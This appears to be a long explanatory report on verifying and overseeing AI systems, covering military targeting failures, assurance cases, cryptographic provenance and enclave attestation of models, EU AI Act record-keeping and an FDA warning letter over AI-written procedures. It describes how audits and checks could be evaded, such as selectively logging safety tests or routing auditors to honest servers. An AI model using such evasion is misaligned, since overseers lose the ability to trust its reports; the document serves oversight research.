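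The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on military autonomy, requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and calls for realistic testing. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates that an officer approved could easily satisfy this rule, because the rule covers how the weapon works and the failure at Minab was in the information the officer had.

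The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy, and in March the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (July 2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause could be limited to fixed targets from the same database until someone had checked them, since pausing every strike could endanger troops. The Pentagon's acquisition process also has no structured way to test requirements that forbid a behaviour, according to Fasano and Silva. A ban on striking targets with expired evidence would be one such requirement.

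### Finding failures between people and AI at the design stage

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to find such failures before anyone builds the system. They intend it for uses such as an AI assistant in a command-and-control system. It has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do. Both follow a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds.
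2. Mark each point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of those points.
4. Make each failure specific to the application.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

The list of failures in the third step comes from two "lenses". The first is whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. The second is a set of six questions about the machine. The examples in the last column are invented and concern a targeting assistant.

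| Behaviour | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It mislabels 1 building in 50 |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most errors concern buildings on former bases |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | A building ranks 12th in one run and 300th in the next |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly alter the output? | Moving the coordinates by two metres changes the label |
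| Uncertainty | Does the output convey how confident the system is? | A label from a 2013 image looks as firm as one from last week |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the operating envelope? | Accuracy collapses on an unfamiliar type of compound |

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictional assistant for air traffic controllers, which recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. In one failure, the controller can't understand the recommendation. They trace this forwards to its consequences and find that the controller may start to ignore the assistant or may follow it without understanding it. They also trace it backwards to two possible causes, unfamiliar data and a landing sequence that keeps changing when the input changes slightly. One of their remedies is to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. In a targeting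 office, an officer who approved 300 recommendations in a row would warrant review.

If Maven's designers had asked the question about uncertainty, they might have displayed the age of the evidence. The unread note from 2019 would have been harder to find, because the method examines the points where information passes between a person and a machine. The note had no effect because no such point existed between the analyst's tool and the target database. Anyone using the method would also have to ask which connections are missing. STPA may be better at this, because it looks for missing feedback across the whole control structure. Larwood and colleagues present their method as an addition to established safety analysis, and they have not yet shown how many failures it finds in a real project.

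### Assurance claims for military AI

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising the evidence for a military AI system around explicit claims. Several of the authors work in the Pentagon's AI office, but the framework does not bind any programme. The top-level claim is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers support this claim with an assurance case, which is like the safety cases described earlier but also covers effectiveness, cybersecurity, law and ethics. An assurance plan sets out how they will build the case and keep it valid.

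For a targeting system, the top-level claim might depend on three narrower ones:

- Recent evidence supports the recorded use of every building on the strike list.
- The approving officer sees the date of that evidence and any conflicting report.
- No expired record can reach the strike list without a named person's exception.

Testers could check the third claim by submitting expired records and seeing whether any got through. Checking the first claim would require regular sampling. If analysts re-examined 300 randomly chosen targets and found no errors, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. An error rate near that limit could still mean about ten wrong buildings in a day of 1,000 strikes.

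Kapusta and colleagues warn that a system can pass several separate reviews and still have a weakness that involves more than one of them. Their example is a robot that passes its mechanical safety review and its cybersecurity test, although neither team has examined whether manipulated sensor data could make it move dangerously. Similarly, one office could approve Maven's software and another the target database without either asking what happens when fast software uses old records.

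The framework lets developers choose their risk assessment methods, and they could still define the scope too narrowly. If the case for Maven assumed that its input data were correct, the strike on the school would fall outside the claim, and the case would not have to change. However, the framework calls for new checks at regular intervals and after significant events. A strike that killed about 120 children should trigger a check of both the database and the software.

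## Proving which model and data were used

The social network X has published much of the code that picks posts for its "For You" feed, but reading the code does not show that X's servers run it. The same problem arises with any AI system that stays on its owner's computers, and it matters because a safety test is useful only if it concerns the model people actually use. Cryptography and special hardware can partly solve this problem by showing that nobody has altered a record and, within limits, which program a machine is running, but they don't show whether the record was true in the first place.

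### X's published recommendation code

X's feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers, and a neural network based on Grok, a family of language models, ranks them all (X, 2026). Researchers found an early release of the code unhelpful, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Experts noted that one release seemed to lack the numbers that determine how much each kind of reaction counts, according to Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*.

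X added those numbers on 13 August 2026, along with the code that filters posts. Slashdot reports that the release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and that outsiders can run parts of it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it.

Even with these numbers, an outsider cannot reproduce a feed without the network's weights, the values it learned in training. The network predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each way, and the code multiplies each probability by its number and adds the results. Suppose a like counts 1 and a copied link 40:

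| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a copied link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 |
| B | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

Post B ranks first. If a retrained model predicted only a 0.4% chance that someone would copy post B's link, the post's score would fall to 0.21 and post A would rank first, even though the code had not changed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the network's live weights among the parts that X withheld.

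Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, helped with the release at the invitation of SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) warns that publishing the weights alone could lead to fraud and would not even establish which system the platform X had released. Spammers could presumably test posts on their own copy until they found some that ranked well. X could also publish one set of weights and run another on its servers.

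Elon Musk, who controls X, promised in July that outside reviewers would confirm that the published code matches the code on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later, X had not named the reviewers or explained the procedure, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026). Pensler's *Auf GitHub* mentions that unnamed researchers saw the code before its release, but reading the code can't show whether X's servers run it. It is unclear whether anyone has checked the servers.

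X also offers users a file showing how its ranking system has treated their posts. In *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes the company's hope that people can judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach". The file can help users spot a mistaken label, but because it comes from X, they can't use it to verify that X is telling the truth.

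### From a dataset to a running model

A provenance record needs a vocabulary. The most general is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published in 2013. PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a file of weights. An activity, such as a training run, uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. With these terms, an engineer can record that training run 12 used dataset D and generated weights W, and that the ranking team was responsible for the run.

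Someone could swap the file behind a name like "dataset D" or "weights W". A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that identified files in the AI agent's log, reveals the swap. The common SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would take about eight minutes to hash a terabyte of weights.

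A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who vouches for it. To show this, the maker adds a digital signature, which it computes from the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has edited the record since it was signed.

Attestations, the signed statements of what went into a step and what came out, form a chain when the output of one step appears among the inputs of the next. In this invented chain for a ranking model, short codes stand in for the full hashes:

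| Step | Inputs | Output | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Posts and reactions from March | Dataset d7 | Data team |
| Train | Dataset d7, training code c2 | Weights 9f | Training cluster |
| Evaluate | Weights 9f, test set t4 | Report r8 | Outside tester |
| Deploy | Weights 9f, ranking code c5 | Live service | Server hardware |

An auditor starts with the live service and works backwards. If the last row listed weights 3b instead of 9f, the auditor would know that the tester had evaluated a different model. Even if the weights differed only because of a harmless update, the test report would not cover the weights in the live service.

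### A public log

The company could still replace the whole chain with a new one signed with the same keys. To prevent this, it can enter the hash of each attestation in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then repeatedly joining the hashes in pairs and hashing each pair until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

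Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, and an auditor wants proof that C is among them:

1. The auditor hashes C.
2. The log supplies the hash of D. The auditor joins the two and hashes them to get the hash for CD.
3. The log supplies the hash for AB, and the auditor computes the one for ABCD.
4. The log supplies the hash for EFGH, and the auditor computes the root.

If the result matches the published root, C is in the log. The log had to supply three hashes because 8 is 2³. For a million entries, it would have to supply 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576:

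hashes needed = log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9, rounded up to 20

The 20 hashes in a proof take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, while a list of all million hashes would take up 32 megabytes. A log with two million entries would need only one more hash per proof. A similar calculation shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

A dishonest operator could show one root to auditors and another to the public. Independent organisations can prevent this by signing and comparing the roots they see. Browsers rely on logs of the same design to detect fraudulent website certificates, so the technique has worked at a very large scale.

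A log would be valuable in X's case even if the weights stayed secret. If X logged the hash of every version before using it, outsiders would know how often the system changed, and X could not later give investigators a different version from the one it had logged.

### Existing schemes

Engineers rarely need to build their own tools for proving which model and data were used. Most existing schemes come from work to protect ordinary software from tampering on its way from author to users.

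| Scheme | What it adds | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | One signature that covers the hashes of all of a model's files | NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025 |
| in-toto | A common format for attestations, and rules on who may carry out each step | The main registries for JavaScript and Python packages accept attestations in this format |
| SLSA | Levels of protection for the process that builds software; at level 3, the build's own steps cannot reach the signing key | GitHub's build service can produce SLSA records |
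| SPDX and CycloneDX | Bills of materials, which list a product's components, including datasets and base models | Common for ordinary software; CycloneDX added AI models in 2023 and SPDX in 2024 |

The schemes complement each other. A bill of materials may list someone else's model as the base for a new one, a signature shows who made that claim, and an in-toto attestation describes the training run that produced the new model from the base. In 2025, the Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller combined open formats like these with trusted hardware and a public log in a prototype called Atlas, and tried it on two machine-learning pipelines.

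Tang observes that frontier releases lack the kind of identity that operating systems have, so "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow. Tang goes too far in describing reproducible builds as the norm for proprietary operating systems. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the source code and get exactly the same file, which outsiders can't do without the source. But the contrast with operating systems is real, and frontier models are even harder for outsiders to reproduce. Few could afford to repeat the training run, and small differences in rounding would probably give them different weights anyway.

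### Checking the running model

A signature on a file of weights does not show that a server has loaded that file. Hardware attestation comes closer. Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The chip can then prove to an outsider what is inside:

1. The outsider sends a random number that nobody has used before.
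2. The chip hashes the program it has loaded, and the program hashes the weights.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key from its manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the public log.

The random number stops the server from replaying an old answer. With this procedure, X could prove that a server was running the published ranking code with a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights.

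MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a live test of the approach involving Google. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with safety questions that Google had not seen, and Google did not want to hand over the weights. Both sides approved the code and used hardware attestation to confirm that the enclave would run it. The encrypted questions and weights were then loaded, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This is good evidence that two parties can test a commercial model without sharing their secrets. To extend the result to the public service, Google would also have to attest that the service uses the same weights.

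Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that running the chip in its protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models and long texts by almost nothing. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip.

Tang proposes three steps that build on such hardware. The name of each deployed version would include a hash. The developer would run its published safety tests in an enclave that records the complete transcripts. The developer would also place a copy of the model in escrow, to be opened on a preset schedule, so that anyone could later check the hash and repeat the tests.

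Repeating a test exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in AI, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A busy server may group its calculations differently each time, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Tang therefore calls for deterministic inference, which fixes the order. Without it, an auditor who got a different answer could not easily tell whether the model had changed.

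Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the reliance on trusted hardware. They let a developer prove that a model with a given hash produced a given output without revealing the weights, but they are much slower than trusted hardware. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. A platform could not generate a proof for every feed, but it could for a small random sample.

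### Blocking unsourced values before they enter a record

All of these tools help an auditor after the event. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) instead proposes blocking bad entries before they reach the engineering model, a linked database of a product's requirements, parts and calculations. AI tools have begun to write to such databases as well as read them.

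One example is a public reconstruction of Apollo 11. Its database lists the thrust of one F-1 engine as 6,770 kilonewtons and the number of first-stage engines as five. Together they produce 33.85 meganewtons, which is below the database's minimum of 34.5 meganewtons. The database doesn't compute the total, flag the shortfall, or record why the rocket has five engines instead of four or six.

Language models tend to fill such gaps from their training data. Gower and colleagues asked three commercial models 15 questions of this sort. When the prompt added pressure such as a deadline, 9 of 15 answers contained material that the database could not support, all of it historically plausible. The researchers then wrote the missing sources and statuses by hand and instructed the models to follow them. Without the pressure, only one unsupported answer remained in 45 trials. With the pressure, the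 number of unsupported answers fell by about half.

These results concern reading. For writing, the researchers specify eight rules, and the database would refuse any entry that broke one:

- Every value needs a source, and every number needs a calculation or an explicit "unresolved" mark.
- Every value needs a status from a fixed list, so that nobody mistakes an assumption for a verified result.
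- Anyone who lowers a value's status must give a name, a date and a reason.
- A safety-critical value needs a complete history and a link to evidence that opens.
- The database rejects unsigned entries from an AI and holds signed ones in quarantine.
- An entry leaves quarantine only after a review by someone other than the AI that proposed it.
- No value may depend on itself, even through a chain of other values.
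- Every reference must lead to exactly one item, and conflicting claims about an item are blocked.

Blocking an entry early has a clear advantage over auditing it later when other work depends on it. If an AI invents a thrust figure on Monday, engineers may use it to size the tanks by Friday, and an auditor who finds the mistake a month later must trace all the work that relied on it.

The disadvantage is the time it takes to review every entry. If an AI proposes 1,000 values a week and each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours. Gower and colleagues would allow lighter checks for less critical values. If 100 of the 1,000 were safety-critical and reviewers sampled 5% of the rest, the work would fall to about 12 hours, but most of the AI's values would be entered without human review.

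The AI would also fill in its own sources, which saves labour but allows errors. The rules check that a link opens, not that the page supports the value. The researchers acknowledge this risk, along with those of careless reviews, stolen keys and people marking everything "unresolved". They have specified the rules for writing but have not built or tested them. The proposal seems most promising for numbers with a clear derivation, such as total thrust, and less so for judgements like the choice of five engines.

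### Accurate records of false statements

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed an exact statement, but not that the statement is true. Suppose a data team signs the statement "dataset d7 contains no posts from private accounts" after overlooking a folder that contains some. The statement is false even though the signature is valid, the hash matches, and the entry is in the log. Similarly, the record of the Minab school could have had a valid signature while listing the building as a military site.

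Cryptography still helps because it establishes who said what and when. If investigators later find private posts in d7, the team cannot claim that it signed something else. Finding such posts requires inspecting the data, so an independent reviewer who examines a random sample can detect problems that more signatures would not reveal.

Records can also be incomplete. If a developer runs ten safety tests and logs only the best one, the log is misleading even though every entry is true. The best answer is to log the plan for each test before running it, so that a plan without a result stands out. This works only for tests that the developer announces. A gateway should automatically record an agent's actions, because much can happen in runs that nobody thought to review, as OpenAI's Medicare incident shows.

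### Missing histories of training data

Many datasets are older than these schemes, and developers have copied, merged and filtered them so often that nobody can reconstruct where everything came from. A developer can hash such a dataset today, but that documents its history only from today onward. The developer should record the earlier history as "unknown", much like the "unresolved" mark that Gower and colleagues propose. A deployer can then decide whether that is acceptable. It may be fine for a feed of jokes, but a hospital might insist on a model whose data have a known origin.

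A developer may have trained a model on more than the documented dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how to detect this. The developer commits in advance to the data and the random choices, and saves the weights at many points during training. A verifier can then rerun a few segments of the training to check whether the declared data produce the next saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences.

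Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 30 of them at random, for 3% of the cost of training. If the developer used undeclared data in a tenth of the stretches, the chance of catching it is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the developer used them in only one stretch, the chance of detection is 3%. Spot checks are therefore good at finding a large undeclared source but poor at catching a few poisoned documents. The verifier also needs access to the data and to powerful computers, which rules out most members of the public.

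### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the ranking team's key could sign tampered weights, and every check would pass. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from two people with separate keys, or by using keys that expire quickly. Sigstore, a free service that works with OpenSSF Model Signing, issues certificates that last ten minutes and ties them to an identity such as an email address. It also logs each signature, so the team can watch for any it did not make. After a theft, the times in the log help separate genuine signatures from forged ones.

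The keys inside chips are harder to replace. In 2025, however, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that reads the memory traffic of modern servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which an attacker can use to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a minor worry for a company defending against hackers but a serious one in an audit, where the company under examination usually owns the machine. An auditor could ask for the servers to be kept in someone else's data centre, or inspect and seal them. Both are expensive, and neither is likely for the whole of X's fleet.

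### Models that change behind an interface

Most people use AI through a website or an app and never receive the model's weights. The provider can change the model at any time without changing its name. Users can ask the same questions every day and compare the answers. This takes little effort and catches large changes, but it can't distinguish a small update from ordinary variation.

A better approach is for the provider to sign each output with a signature that ties it to particular weights. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. The page also says developers have their own reason to want this, since it would reveal tampering by an insider.

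The signed identity has to cover the model's weights, hidden instructions, filters and tools, as well as any scoring code, because a change to any of these can alter the system's behaviour. X, for example, can alter a feed by changing a single number in the scoring code. A platform may also run several versions at once to compare them, so an auditor needs to know which one produced a given feed.

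Random checks could deter a platform from falsifying its log, even if they don't cover every server. If auditors requested attestations for 300 randomly chosen feeds and all matched the log, the 3/n rule would put the share of mismatched feeds below about 1%. The platform must not be able to recognise the auditors' accounts, or it could send them to the only server that runs the published code.

### Secrecy

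Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. Weights are valuable and can be misused, test questions stop being useful once a developer has trained on them, and the data behind a feed record what millions of people read. Hashes are a partial solution, because a company can publish the hash of a secret file now and prove later that the file has not changed.

A hash does not protect a secret that is easy to guess. If X had published only the hash of the number 40, anyone could have hashed every number from 1 to 100 and found the match. Combining the secret with a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the random number stays hidden until the secret is revealed.

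Tang's escrow would eventually open the model itself, for example once public models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. This suits research into old models and discourages lying, because lies would eventually be exposed, but it is less help to someone the model harms this year. An enclave test like AVERI's gives an answer sooner, but it requires trusting the chip and whoever has access to it.

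For X's feed, the most practical arrangement is probably for the company to log a hash of every version, let a few named auditors examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement, and answer random attestation requests from ordinary accounts. All three measures would keep users' reading histories private. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but it could choose them for their independence.

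## Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act and a US drug inspection

From December 2027, the European Union will require companies to keep detailed records about AI systems that it considers high-risk, such as tools that score loan applicants. The records include test results, logs and incident reports, and most companies will judge for themselves whether they have complied. American drug manufacturers have worked under strict record-keeping rules for decades. In April 2026, the FDA warned one of them, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records.

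### A loan-scoring tool under the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. They include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Some systems on the list are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that scores people for loans does not qualify for this exemption because it profiles individuals.

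Suppose a software company with 40 employees builds such a tool and sells it to a bank. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on income, debts and payment history. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 60 unless a loan officer overrides the score. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it.

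| Record | Who produces it | Contents | Minimum retention | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Company | Foreseeable risks, tests, countermeasures, remaining risk | 10 years | Authorities |
| Data governance records | Company | Origin and preparation of the data, assumptions, bias checks, known gaps | 10 years | Authorities |
| Technical documentation | Company | Design, testing, oversight measures, changes, monitoring plan | 10 years | Authorities |
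| Instructions for use | Company | Purpose, accuracy, limitations, how to oversee the tool | 10 years | Bank, authorities |
| Automatic logs | The tool itself | Events that help people spot risks and monitor its operation | Six months, or as financial law requires | Whoever controls the logs, authorities |
| Rights impact assessment | Bank | Who is affected, possible harms, oversight, complaints procedure | None stated | Bank, authorities |
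| Declaration of conformity | Company | Signed statement that the tool meets the requirements | 10 years | Authorities |
| Incident report | Company, after an alert from the bank | What happened and what the company did about it | None stated | Authorities |

Authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete data they no longer need. The applicants see none of these records. The bank must tell them that it uses the tool, and they can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision or complain to an authority. An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain the documents, but since a 2026 amendment it must request them through the authority that supervises the product.

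### Risks, data and documentation

The company must identify the tool's foreseeable risks and remove them through design where it can, before using controls and warnings. It must also test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act requires these thresholds to be "appropriate" but gives no numbers, unlike the aviation rules that limit a minor failure to 1 in 1,000 flight hours. A company could therefore choose a lenient threshold, document it fully and pass.

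The company might allow the tool to refuse at most 10% of applicants who would have repaid, and at most 12% in any age group. Suppose its test data include 200 such applicants over 65, and the tool refuses 24 of them. The measured rate is 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The company would need about 1,014 such applicants over 65 to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points, according to the formula used earlier for the eye-screening system.

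A file that recorded only "12%, passed" would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how little the company knew. Every rate should appear with the number of people tested.

A more serious problem is that the company trains its tool on past loans, so the data don't show whether the people banks refused would have repaid. If loan officers used to turn down reliable people from one neighbourhood, the data contain few examples that could correct the mistake. The Act requires providers to identify such gaps and consider how to address them. A bank could fill this gap by lending to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, if lending law allows it. If 440 of 500 such people repaid and the other 60 cost the bank €2,000 each, the information would cost €120,000.

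Checking for bias may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. Providers may use such data only when other data is not enough, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion protects applicants, but an auditor may then be unable to repeat the check. In that case, the provider's record of how it did the check becomes the main evidence.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the tool's purpose and version, its design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of its training data, its accuracy for specific groups, and the changes the company has made. Test reports need a date and the signature of a responsible person. The company must also explain why its performance measures suit the tool, and an authority could challenge that explanation if a threshold is lenient.

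### Logs, oversight and incidents

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It specifies the minimum contents of these logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, including who verified each match, but has no such list for credit tools. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and any changes by users. Logging users' changes is particularly important for credit tools, because otherwise nobody can tell whether loan officers ever overrule them.

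The bank must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to reject a score. The company must design the tool so that these people can understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But the Act sets no minimum time per application. An officer with 200 applications a day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is probably enough time to confirm a score but not to question it.

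Six months is a short time to keep logs of loan decisions, because an applicant whom the bank refuses in January might not suspect discrimination until September. If the tool runs on the company's servers and the company controls the logs, the company could lawfully have deleted the entry by then. The bank's contract should therefore specify how long the company keeps them. The bank must keep the logs it controls itself with its other records under financial law, which may require a longer period.

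After release, the company must collect and review evidence of how the tool performs. If the bank discovers a serious incident, it must immediately tell the company and then the authorities. Systematic illegal discrimination would count, because serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The company generally has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare breach after documenting it. The Act's deadline starts only on discovery, but the duty to monitor makes it harder for a company to justify not looking for incidents.

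### The postponement and the missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment under EU law, such as medical devices.

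Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: late technical standards and late national authorities. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of compliance. The three most relevant to records are still known by their draft numbers:

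- prEN 18286, on quality management, entered public consultation in October 2025.
- prEN 18228 covers risk management.
- prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

It is unclear whether any of them has since become official. Without them, the company must describe in detail how it meets each requirement and has no agreed answer to basic questions, such as which events a credit tool should log. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

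Tools that are already on the market get a broader exemption. If the company first sells its tool in November 2027, the duties will not apply until it significantly changes the design, however many more copies it sells. Public authorities must still bring their older systems into compliance by August 2030. The exemption avoids disrupting tools that already work, but it gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid changing the design. An unchanged credit model tends to become less accurate as wages, prices and jobs change. It is also unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

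### Assessment by the provider

Before selling the tool, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas on the high-risk list, including the one that covers credit, the provider does the assessment itself. It reviews its own quality system and documentation, signs the declaration and registers the tool in an EU database. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state to do assessments.

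There are good practical reasons to let providers assess their own tools. They know the tools better than any outsider, and few outside assessors have experience with AI. If every credit, hiring and school admissions tool needed an outside assessment, new versions might wait months, including versions that fix a fault. The Act also requires a new assessment after every substantial modification, so the demand for assessors would continue. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider can avoid some reassessments by describing planned changes in advance, much as the FDA allows for medical devices.

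A company that assesses its own tool profits from passing, yet it chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo also approves its own software, but police officers and school-bus cameras can catch its cars breaking the law, whereas a refused applicant cannot see how the tool treated anyone else. Self-assessment also fails when an honest company does not know what the law requires, as in the Purolea case.

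Using a notified body would not remove the conflict of interest, because the company would choose and pay the assessor. A cheaper improvement would be to have an outsider run one test on data the company had never seen and publish the error rates for each group. The Commission can later require outside assessment for the other seven areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will need some independent tests to judge how well self-assessment has worked, because favourable self-assessments cannot show whether they were right.

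### Costs and incentives

Nobody has measured the full cost of compliance, because the duties have not begun. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The quality system is the larger burden for a small company, because it costs about the same for one product as for twenty. By 2026, the European Union had acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected.

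The amendment therefore lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, complete a simplified documentation form. Many small companies may also simplify parts of their quality system. A simplified form is reasonable if it drops repetition, but even the shortest form should keep the error rates and data gaps, because a 40-person company's tool can score as many applicants as a large company's.

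Fines may give a small company little reason to comply. For most breaches of these duties, the maximum for a small company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. With a turnover of €5 million, the software company would face at most €150,000. If authorities inspected 1 in 50 such companies a year and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €3,000 a year, much less than the cost of a quality system. But authorities can also order a tool off the market, which would threaten a company with only one product far more than a fine.

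### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea, based in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. In the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the agency described insects, filth and leaves in several areas and a loading door that opened the production area to the outside. The firm had also failed to:

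- test its finished drugs for harmful microbes before releasing them
- test its ingredients properly, or check whether its suppliers' own test certificates were reliable
- review production records before releasing each batch
- carry out process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process consistently gives a product that meets its specification

At least one ingredient was of a type that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere when contaminated, though the FDA removed its name from the public letter.

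The firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the standard instructions for making a product. When investigators pointed out the missing process validation, the firm said it had not known this was required because the agent "never told" it.

The FDA found that Purolea had broken the rule that makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures. It did not object to the use of AI to draft them, but if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear every output. The FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation. Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but some were still on sale, so the FDA asked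 how it would verify their quality and told it to be ready to recall them.

Manufacturing Chemist says the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to cite AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. An attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, cautioned that the letter does not mean the FDA opposes AI. The discussion continued in June, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

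The AI was probably not the main cause of Purolea's problems. No document would have kept insects out of the building, and the firm might have skipped basic tests no matter where its procedures came from. The owner's explanation may also have been partly an excuse. The letter is better evidence that a firm can rely on AI for legal advice it cannot check than that AI made Purolea's drugs less safe.

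The missing validation also shows a weakness in the remedy. A reviewer who reads an AI-written procedure line by line can find a wrong temperature but may not notice that a whole document is absent. To catch that, the reviewer needs a list of legal requirements from a source other than the AI, with each requirement linked to the document that meets it. In a small firm, the authorised reviewer may be the same person who asked the AI because they did not know the rules, so the consultant may be more useful than the reviewer's signature.

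### Data integrity in drug manufacture

Drug regulators expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). The FDA explained these principles in guidance in 2018. In an invented example, a worker weighs an ingredient and must record the result.

| Principle | Good record | How an AI could break the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The worker signs the entry | The entry carries the worker's name, but an AI wrote it |
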